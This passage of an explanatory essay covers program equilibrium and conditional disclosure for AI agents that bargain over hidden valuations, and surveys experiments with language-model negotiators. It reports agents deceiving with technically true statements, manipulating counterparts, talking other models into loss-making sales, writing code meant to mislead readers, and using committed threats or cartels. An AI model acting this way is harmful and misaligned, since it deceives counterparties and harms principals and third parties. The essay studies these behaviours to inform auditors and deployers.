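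The program resembles tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, an opponent who defects with probability d faces defection with probability (1 − ε)d, so its expected payoff is 3 − (2 − 3ε)d. If ε is below 2/3, the opponent does best by always cooperating, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium.

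Because the copying program reacts only to behaviour, it doesn't matter how its opponent's code is written. It even cooperates with a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers this case. In the simplest version, the searching program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. It finds one because the copying program either cooperates unconditionally or copies its opponent.

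### Why hidden types make it harder to halt

Oesterheld's program can cooperate unconditionally because it needs no information about the other player, but in the trade example the agreed action depends on the other player's type. Suppose the players want to trade efficiently at the halfway prices of 10, 50 and 90. A buyer with value 100 must pay 50 if the seller's cost is 0 and 90 if it is 80, so her program needs proof of his cost before it can cooperate at all. To get that proof, it has to run the part of his program that determines whether he discloses his cost. That part may in turn run her program, so the two programs can again get stuck in a loop.

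With more than two players, a different problem is that the programs may never halt. Suppose there are three players, and each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that for ε below 1/2, the programs halt with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05, this is about 5%, because each simulation starts almost two more on average and new ones appear faster than old ones end. Private types cause the same problem with only two players, because each program must check both whether the other discloses and how it acts.

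DiGiovanni and Clifton solve both problems with shared random draws. The players' own programs run at level 1, the programs they call run at level 2, and so on. A shared source draws a number U_L between 0 and 1 for each level L, and every call at that level uses the same number. If U_L is below ε, all the programs at level L take their unconditional branch together, however many there are. If each call had its own draw, a whole level would stop only if an exponentially growing number of draws were all below ε at once.

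A call can read the draws for its own level and the next one, U_L and U_{L+1}, but not the number L. If a program could read L, it could defect at level 1, where its action counts, and cooperate at every deeper level, where other programs are only testing it.

### The algorithm

DiGiovanni and Clifton's program accepts two kinds of call. An action call returns an action, and a disclosure call returns a list of the players who receive proof of the owner's type. The program is meant to carry out the agreed outcome rule μ and to fall back on the punishment policy τ if somebody deviates.

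An action call at level L works as follows.

1. If U_{L+1} is not low, make a disclosure call to every other program. If any of them fails to disclose, return the punishment.
2. If all of them disclose and U_L is low, return the agreed action without checking anything else. This is the unconditional branch.
3. If all of them disclose and U_L is not low, make an action call to every other program. Return the agreed action if they all play their part of μ, and the punishment if not.
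4. If U_{L+1} is low, make only truncated disclosure calls, which stop as soon as the program they run tries to call another one. Return the agreed action if all the others disclose, and the punishment if not.

A disclosure call at level L has three steps.

1. If U_L is low, disclose to everyone.
2. Otherwise, make a disclosure call and an action call to every other program. If they all disclose and play their part of μ, disclose to everyone.
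3. If some don't, disclose only to those programs that disclosed and are carrying out the punishment. If U_{L+1} is low, disclose to every program that disclosed, whatever its action.

In the last step, punishers can pool their types, except when U_{L+1} is low, because an honest program may then be cooperating unconditionally instead of punishing.

The truncated calls ensure that the program halts. If U_{L+1} is low, an honest program at level L + 1 discloses at once without making any calls, so truncation doesn't affect it. The action call at level L then receives the required proof and can return the agreed action. If U_L is also low, the disclosure calls at level L end at once too. The program therefore halts after two low draws in a row. These have probability ε² at any given pair of neighbouring levels, so they eventually occur.

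### A run between two copies

Suppose the buyer's value is 100, the seller's cost is 80, and the agreed outcome is a sale at 90. Both submit this program with ε = 0.05, and the first four draws are 0.62, 0.48, 0.03 and 0.02. The table starts at the deepest level because each level passes its result to the one above.

| Level | Draw | Disclosure calls | Action calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | disclose at once | none needed |
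| 3 | 0.03 | disclose at once | agreed action, after truncated calls to level 4 |
| 2 | 0.48 | disclose, because level 3 disclosed and cooperated | agreed action, after truncated calls to level 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | none needed | agreed action, because level 2 disclosed and cooperated |

At level 1, the buyer pays 90 and the seller hands over the good. Low draws determine where the chain ends, so other draws would change the depth of the run. The outcome would be the same, because cooperation at one level leads to cooperation at the level above.

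### A program that discloses and then defects

Suppose the buyer submits a program that always proves her value but never pays, while the seller still uses the algorithm. His action call at level 1 has three possible results.

| U_1 | U_2 | What the seller's program does | Probability if ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not low | not low | sees her disclose, sees that she won't pay, keeps the good | 90.25% |
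| low | not low | sees her disclose, hands over the good unconditionally | 4.75% |
| either | low | sees her disclose in a truncated call, hands over the good | 5% |

The buyer gets the good for free with probability 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75%. This is worth 9.75 to her on average, less than the 30 she would expect from honest trade with a seller of unknown cost, so she has no reason to use this program.

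The buyer does better with a subtler program, which follows the algorithm except that its action call pays nothing when the draw for its own level, U_L, is low. If U_1 is low, the seller hands over the good and she doesn't pay. The seller's program never detects this, because it checks her action at level 2 only when U_2 is not low, and her program then pays. She saves the average price of 70 with probability ε, so her expected gain is 3.5 if ε = 0.05. Oesterheld's original program can't be exploited this way, because its draws are private and an opponent can't see when it will cooperate unconditionally.

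### How close this is to an equilibrium

Since such gains are possible, the programs form only an approximate equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no type of any player can gain more than

δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by submitting a different program, provided that it halts whenever the programs it calls halt. Here u is the largest payoff any player can get.

The formula comes from the first two draws. With probability (1 − ε)², neither is low, and a deviator faces the punishment, which leaves her with at most her agreed payoff x. Otherwise she gets at most u. Her expected payoff is therefore at most (1 − ε)²x + (1 − (1 − ε)²)u, which is less than x + δ if x and u are positive. (The formula makes no sense if every payoff is negative, so the payoffs may have to be shifted first.)

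In the trade example, nobody can get more than 100 from a player who uses the algorithm, so u is 100. The bound is then about 2.0 for ε = 0.01 and 10.8 for ε = 0.05. The subtle program's gains of 0.7 and 3.5 are well below these bounds.

A small ε makes the program safer but slower.

| ε | Largest possible gain, δ | Average levels until two low draws in a row | Average simulations in Oesterheld's program |
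|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.8 | 420 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 10,100 | 99 |

The depth grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε because the program needs two low draws in a row. For the case of a deviating program, DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof uses three low draws in a row, which take about a million levels on average to occur if ε = 0.01.

The number of calls is a bigger problem than the depth. With two players, each call can make two more, so the number of calls can double at each level, and no computer could finish even 100 levels that way. But most of these calls are duplicates. Cooper and colleagues avoid the same rapid growth in their own programs by storing each result the first time it is computed. Doing this in DiGiovanni and Clifton's algorithm would leave four different calls per level with two players, or about 40,000 in an average run with ε = 0.01. The shared random source would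 have to store the results, since the programs must not have access to the number of the level they are on.

In Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld suggests another shortcut. A compiler could recognise that two copies of his program will only call each other until one cooperates, and return "cooperate" without running those calls.

### What can go wrong

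**The source code may contain the type.** If the buyer's program includes the line "my value is 100", the seller can read her value without disclosing his cost. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules and showing only the strategy. But the seller's program still has to run hers with her true value to find out what she will do, and it must not be able to inspect that run. Their other suggestion, which resembles the secure hardware for selling inventions, would solve this problem. Copies of the AI agents read one another's full code in a sealed box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another agent's program has withheld. The players also need assurance that the code they were shown is the code that will run.

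**Truncation can punish a program that would have cooperated.** One refusal can spread through the whole run, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's claim that this happens with low probability is true of a single call but not of a whole run. Suppose the buyer's program uses ε = 0.05 and the seller's uses 0.01. At a level where the draw is 0.03, her program makes a truncated call to his disclosure program. The draw is above his ε, so his program tries to call hers before disclosing. The truncation stops it, and her program returns the punishment. One level up, his program receives this result and refuses too, then hers refuses in response, and so on up to level 1. Roughly four runs in five have a draw between 0.01 and 0.05 before a lower one. In most of these, one player carries out the deal and the other doesn't, because only one of the two chains of calls contains the refusal. Programs that differ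 only in ε can therefore do worse than programs that refuse to trade, so the players must agree on ε as well as on the outcome.

**The programs may aim for different outcomes.** Programs that test each other's behaviour don't need identical wording, but they do need the same plan. If the buyer's program aims for a price of 50 and the seller's for 40, they usually fail to trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that developers coordinate on a plan or write programs that accept several fair ones.

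**A deviator can learn the punishers' types.** If U_{L+1} is low, a disclosure call gives proof of its player's type to any program that discloses to it, even one that has defected. A deviating program also seems able to keep calling itself until it reaches a level with a low draw, where everyone discloses, and then pass the information back up through its choice of actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their program may disclose to a player it punishes, but their proof still caps the deviator's payoff at what she could get without knowing the others' types. That cap can fail in games like the earlier guessing example, however small ε is, but it holds in the trade example because the punishment there doesn't depend on secrecy.

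### Later work on programs that simulate each other

Cooper and colleagues ask which outcomes programs can sustain if they can get information about one another only by simulation. Oesterheld's program observes just one simulated action. With three players, it can simulate one of the others at random, but the result doesn't always show who cheated first. In one of their examples, player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 only by taking 3 units of payoff from one and giving them to the other. If player 1's program observes player 2 defecting, player 2 may be cheating or may be punishing player 3 for cheating.

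Their own program simulates a whole repeated game. It uses its random sequence to draw the number of past rounds, then runs all the programs for each of these rounds. It gives them shortened copies of the sequence so that they act as they would in an earlier round. The number of rounds left always shrinks, so the programs halt, and the full history shows who defected first. Like DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs, these programs can't detect whether they are in a simulation.

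If the programs share their random sequence, they can sustain any payoffs that a lottery over actions can produce, as long as every player gets strictly more than they would under the punishment. This result is close to the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues for known payoffs, but it does not require exact copies.

The players can create the shared sequence themselves with a jointly controlled lottery. Each player puts a random seed in their program, and the programs combine the seeds. But finite seeds give a finite sequence, so there is a last possible round. A program that reached that round could defect safely, since no other program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit if the seeds are long, but they leave the question to future work.

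Without shared randomness, programs can sustain fewer outcomes. In another example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. Pirate 1 can defect and take 14. The others can stop her only if both hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose she defects three quarters of the time. The others can detect this by simulating her program, but their random draws are independent of hers, so each hires a lawyer at most three quarters of the time and not necessarily when she defects. Her expected share is then 10.75. If the others respond by defecting too, it is still about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs of this kind can sustain 10 for each pirate, however they simulate one another.

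DiGiovanni and Clifton's shared draws make the algorithm halt. A common source of randomness also helps with punishment, because it lets several punishers act at the same moment.

Cooper and colleagues' results don't cover private types. Their programs return only actions, and all the players know the payoffs. In the trade example, a buyer's program of this kind could simulate many rounds of bargaining and still have no basis for choosing between paying 50 and paying 90, unless the seller's program could also prove his cost.

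## Judging what AI agents can achieve when they bargain over hidden valuations

Companies already let AI agents bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. An agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, usually has a valuation to hide, such as the most it would pay. A deployer or auditor can judge what two such agents can achieve by answering five questions in order.

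### Five questions

1. Where is the valuation, and can the principal prove it? It may be in the agent's prompt (the written instructions a language model starts with), in records the agent can look up, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Audited accounts can prove a seller's cost. A prompt proves only what the principal typed, and a valuation buried in the weights is hard even to find.
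2. Does the agent become bound before or after the principal learns the valuation? A firm that deploys one agent for a year of purchases fixes its behaviour before knowing what each purchase will be worth, so it commits early. But if it can withdraw the agent whenever its value turns out to be low, it has in effect committed late.
3. What can the other side read? The valuation may leak through the agent's code, or through offers that climb predictably towards its limit.
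4. Will the agents carry out their punishments? Refusing to trade is usually in the refuser's own interest, but a model may give in under pressure. Deployers can test for this with cases where no price suits both sides, counting how often the agent agrees to a deal anyway. They should also check whether the agents can start new talks after a refusal.
5. Do both sides aim for the same outcome? Two agents with perfect commitments still fail if each insists on a different price rule.

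The table shows what the agents can reach in equilibrium, depending on the answers. The last column gives the highest expected surplus in the trade example, or the only possible surplus if the agents' behaviour allows just one.

| Situation | What the agents can reach | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't bind themselves | equilibria of the base game | 0 |
| Nobody can prove a valuation, and the seller's agent names the price after talks | only what survives the seller's wish to exploit what he hears | 30 |
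| Nobody can prove a valuation, and the agents become bound after learning theirs | feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational payoffs | 33⅓ |
| The same, but each side can read the other's contract | fewer payoffs in general, the same ones if types are independent and values private | 33⅓ |
| The same, but nothing enforces punishments | payoffs that beat what each type expects after a breakdown | 33⅓ |
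| The seller's agent can read the buyer's value and then names the price | the seller takes the buyer's whole gain | 35 |
| The agents become bound before learning their valuations | incentive compatible payoffs that benefit each principal on average | 35 |
| At least one side can prove its valuation, under a price rule fixed in advance | payoffs that are incentive compatible for whatever stays unproved | 35 |
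| Each agent proves its valuation only to agents bound by the agreed rule | all feasible and interim individually rational payoffs | 35 |
| The agents insist on different outcomes | punishment payoffs | 0 |

Agents can achieve a high total surplus while one principal gets none of it. If the seller's agent can read whether the buyer's value is 20 or 100, it asks for exactly that amount, as long as it covers the seller's cost. Every efficient trade takes place, but the buyer's expected gain is 0. Under the best rule for hidden valuations, a buyer with value 100 could have expected to gain 33⅓.

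### What an agent's code can prove

Suppose the buyer's agent runs a short program that takes her value as input, reports it and pays the agreed price. The seller's agent can inspect this program, and secure hardware can certify that it is the one running. But neither check verifies the input, so a buyer with value 100 can enter 20, and the program will report 20.

At the halfway prices, a principal gains by misinforming her agent. An honest program therefore only shifts the incentive to lie from the agent to the principal, so the truthfulness test has to cover what principals tell their agents. The rule with a surplus of 33⅓ passes because a principal gains nothing under it by misinforming her agent.

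An experiment by Liang and Xu shows how much such inputs can matter. Their prompts give each side's patience as a number that sets how much value a deal loses with each round of delay. A principal can write any number in the prompt, whatever its real patience. The experiment's design could explain part of the variation in how agents divided the surplus, and this number accounted for 90% of that part. Principals can therefore gain by giving their agents a false number, though the most profitable one depends on the model and on which side the model takes.

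To prove a valuation, a principal needs evidence from outside the agent, such as accounts signed by an auditor whose signature the program can check. Sellers are more likely than buyers to have such evidence, and in the trade example, proof from the seller alone is enough for a surplus of 35.

Even the rule is hard to show if the agent is a neural network rather than a short program. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. They also write that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and commitment abilities their theorem assumes, and present it as an ideal to work towards.

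### How language models bargain with private values

In recent experiments, language models exchange messages and offers. The experiments show whether the agents behave like the players in the commitment theorems, but they don't test the theorems directly because the agents have no commitment devices that respond to each other.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 600 products. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to agree. Only 400 of the products had a price that suited both sides, and the agents weren't told which. The possible costs and values overlapped, as in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, so no equilibrium could have realised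 every gain from trade. The agents closed between 86% and 98% of the deals that could benefit both sides, depending on the model and its role.

The results in the 200 hopeless cases are more worrying. OpenAI's o3, playing the buyer, talked GPT-4.1 into selling at a loss in 11.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. It never succeeded against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu found the same weakness in a different setting, where a buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a payment. Across 9,840 negotiations among nine models, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

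Under the theorems, no type ends up with less than it could secure by refusing. That guarantee fails for an agent that doesn't refuse when it should, so a deployer needs a hard limit enforced outside the model, such as a payment system that blocks any price above the principal's value.

One-shot commitment games also leave out losses from delay. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in equilibrium, and at the experiment's discount rates this delay eliminated 21% to 34% of the possible surplus. Commitment devices that settle everything at once would avoid this loss.

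Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied misreporting. Five models each bargained over groceries in 320 negotiations of up to six rounds, and between 97.5% and 100% ended in a deal. We can learn little about the problem of hidden types from this success, because the sellers' and buyers' price ranges never overlapped. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's lowest acceptable price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's limit was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would have suited every pair without either side reporting its limit.

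The agents still misled each other. A language model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), where 2 meant withholding information without misleading. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and its role. Agents at this level mostly made technically true but misleading statements.

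Agents didn't gain by misleading the other side. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the buyer got 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both sides' limits, and the seller got 68% when only the buyer did. Economic theory instead predicts that the better-informed side gets most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side made concessions in response to the other side's ambitious opening offers.

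Agents may not stay this ineffective. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a buyer, the price moved in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training it as a seller lowered the score by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price exceeded what the good was worth to the buyer. When one model learned to play both sides against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. The theorems assume that players pursue their own payoffs effectively, which untrained models only partly do. Training for profit brings models closer to that assumption, so truthful rules become more important.

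### Agents that reveal too much

An agent can reveal its limit through its offers without ever stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a $3,000 budget for health insurance that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps show roughly where it will stop. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations between agents that follow a simple formula and trained three standard prediction programs on their offers. The programs estimated the hidden budget to within 5% of the possible range about 82 to 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

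Adding random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, cut these rates to between 33% and 40%, but also lowered the share of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4%. The comparison overstates how well noise protects against prediction, because the prediction programs had trained only on offers without noise. The formula is also far more regular than a language model's bargaining. The leak can't occur in a commitment game where both players submit their devices at the same time, which is a good reason to prefer a single sealed exchange to a long negotiation.

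Language models also reveal private information in their messages. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, gave groups of three to seven agents 200 negotiation tasks in which each agent held private facts relevant to the outcome. Although prompts listed the facts to protect and the penalties for revealing them, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of the protected items and GPT-4 leaked 56.0%, with three other models in between. Most of these leaks were hints, and the models fully disclosed between 5.0% and 10.5% of the protected items. A deployer therefore cannot rely on a prompt to make agents keep secrets from a deviator, which some punishments require.

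*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when both sides learn each other's valuations, using ten models that each bargained against a copy of itself. Values and costs lay between 20 and 100, and some price always suited both sides. In one condition the agents knew only that such a price existed, and in another they knew each other's exact numbers.

With up to six messages, the exact numbers raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%. But on a scale where an equal split scores 1, the score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which corresponds to a split of about 96 to 4. Still, seven of the ten models did better with exact numbers under this limit. With only two messages, whoever made the single offer got nearly all the surplus. GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of it when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it.

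In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions with three buyers and three sellers, full information made several models demand so much that profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the others ranked, and 64.1% when they knew every value. These results show the danger that conditional disclosure is meant to avoid, but the researchers didn't test conditional disclosure itself, because they revealed the valuations without first binding the agents to a price rule. Their closest test was a version of a different game, an exchange of several goods, in which a mediator used the exact values to propose deals that maximised the total gain, and the agents came close to that maximum.

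### Agents that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can understand the kind of program that program equilibrium relies on. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time on programs without informative names or comments, and 84.2% of the time when all the names were meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that act randomly, which matters because DiGiovanni and Clifton's program needs random draws in order to halt.

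In the trade example, if the seller's agent mistakenly rejected an honest buyer one time in eight, the surplus would fall from 33⅓ to about 29. The players would do better if the seller asked for 100, which yields 30.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code, and after every ten rounds both agents could study the results and write new programs. Some agents had instructions to cooperate without deceiving, some to deceive where useful, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code designed to mislead anyone reading it, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

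In a simulation of which instructions would spread in a large population, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pure score maximisers took over in a game of collecting coins on a grid.

These agents could read the code that chose their opponent's actions, which is one important assumption of program equilibrium, but everyone knew the payoffs. No experiment here combines readable programs with a hidden valuation, let alone with a way to prove that valuation, so the algorithm for conditional disclosure remains untested with language models.

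### Secrets that come out only with a deal

The secure hardware for selling inventions resembles conditional disclosure, except that the trigger for disclosure is a deal made inside the hardware rather than the other player's device.

*NDAI Agreements* calculates how valuable a secret such hardware can protect. The parties split the secret among several hardware providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of catching each colluder and C is the penalty each pays if the theft comes to light, stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

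Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k.

With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth $1 million, and a group of three with one worth $21 million. The formula behind these figures fits the paper's description, but it doesn't match an inequality printed just before it. A valuation is usually worth less as a secret than an invention is. In the trade example, a strong buyer who expects 33⅓ if her value stays secret can lose at most that much if it leaks.

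The paper also allows for agents that make mistakes. The buyer gives her agent a fixed budget, and the seller's agent rejects any payment that is too low. For example, if the seller's share is 60% and inventions are worth between 0 and 1, the buyer still expects to profit with payment errors of up to 0.6, compared with 0.4 without the budget. A hard limit like this would have protected the weaker models from unprofitable deals.

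Cryptography offers alternatives, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a seller prove one statement about a secret without revealing the rest. *NDAI Agreements* argues that these proofs are a poor fit for inventions because a buyer may not know what to ask. For example, a buyer who asks for proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel might end up with an elephant. Valuations are simpler because the price rule may need only one fact, such as that the audited cost is at least 80. But the proof can't establish that the underlying accounts are accurate.

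Agents must also recognise when they are safe. In 2,000 runs, *Security awareness in LLM agents* put ten models in the role of an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the invention it revealed.

| What the agent knew about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| no secure hardware | 0.303 |
| a claim that the hardware was secure | 0.445 |
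| the claim, and a check that confirmed it | 0.468 |
| the claim, and a check that failed | 0.091 |

Full disclosure would be the inventor's best choice in truly secure hardware, so the agents disclosed far too little even after a successful check. They were also too trusting, because an unverified claim that anyone could have typed raised disclosure by almost half. Responses to a successful check varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o disclosed much less than it had after the claim alone. None of the runs used real secure hardware, so the experiment tests whether agents would use a device that met the theorem's assumptions, not whether such a device exists.

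### Cartels and threats

An outcome that is efficient for the players is not necessarily efficient for everyone affected. In the cartel example, if the firms' costs are 48 and 52 per unit, then without an agreement they make 14 and 8 units, and the price is 58. As a cartel they make only 16 units in total, and the price rises to 64. The firms gain 68 in total, but their customers lose 114.

Better commitments and safer disclosure would make such agreements easier to reach. An auditor should therefore ask who is missing from the negotiation, and a regulator may want to read the contracts the agents can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that code is easier to inspect than a neural network, but leave the case where two agents team up against a third for future work.

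Commitments can also make threats believable. Suppose the seller's agent in the trade example could publish the buyer's confidential data, which would cost her 30 and the seller 10. Without commitments, the threat isn't believable, because carrying it out would hurt the seller too. But a device can bind him to publish unless she pays 25. If her device pays, neither side gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium in which the buyer pays 25 and gets nothing in return. The worst payoff the seller can hold her to is now −30 instead of 0.

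In another equilibrium, the buyer's device never pays and the seller's never publishes. The buyer's deployer can steer towards this equilibrium if she moves before the seller and visibly binds her agent not to pay. A safer remedy is to limit devices so that they can refuse a trade but can't cause other harm.

Players can also apply milder pressure. *NDAI Agreements* notes that a buyer could deliberately give her agent too small a budget, committing herself to pay less than an even split of the gains. Sellers with poor alternatives would have to accept, and others would walk away. Agents may also apply pressure that nobody asked for. Juneja and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved manipulatively in 38.2% of cases, on tasks that were meant to be collaborative.

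### When agents disagree about what is fair

Two agents may both want a fair deal but have different deals in mind, because a game can have several efficient outcomes that are each arguably fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a 2021 paper by Stastny and colleagues, on this problem.

In the trade example, one developer might want the rule that gives the largest surplus while treating buyer and seller equally, which leaves strong types with 33⅓ and weak types with nothing. Another might object that a buyer with value 20 deserves something. Under one rule that gives weak types something, a weak and a strong type trade only half the time, at a price of 0 if the buyer is weak and 100 if the seller is weak, and two strong types always trade at 50. Weak types then expect 5 and strong types 25. Honesty is still a best choice, but the surplus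 falls to 30. Both rules are defensible, and agents that insist on different ones get 0.

Programs that accept several rules would avoid the deadlock, but the other side could exploit them. If the buyer's program accepts any rule with a surplus of 33⅓, the seller's developer can submit a program that accepts only the rule he likes best, which leaves the buyer worse off. Developers could agree on a default rule before they know which side their agents will take. Developers whose agents both buy and sell would have little reason to favour either side, though they could still disagree about how much to give the weak types.
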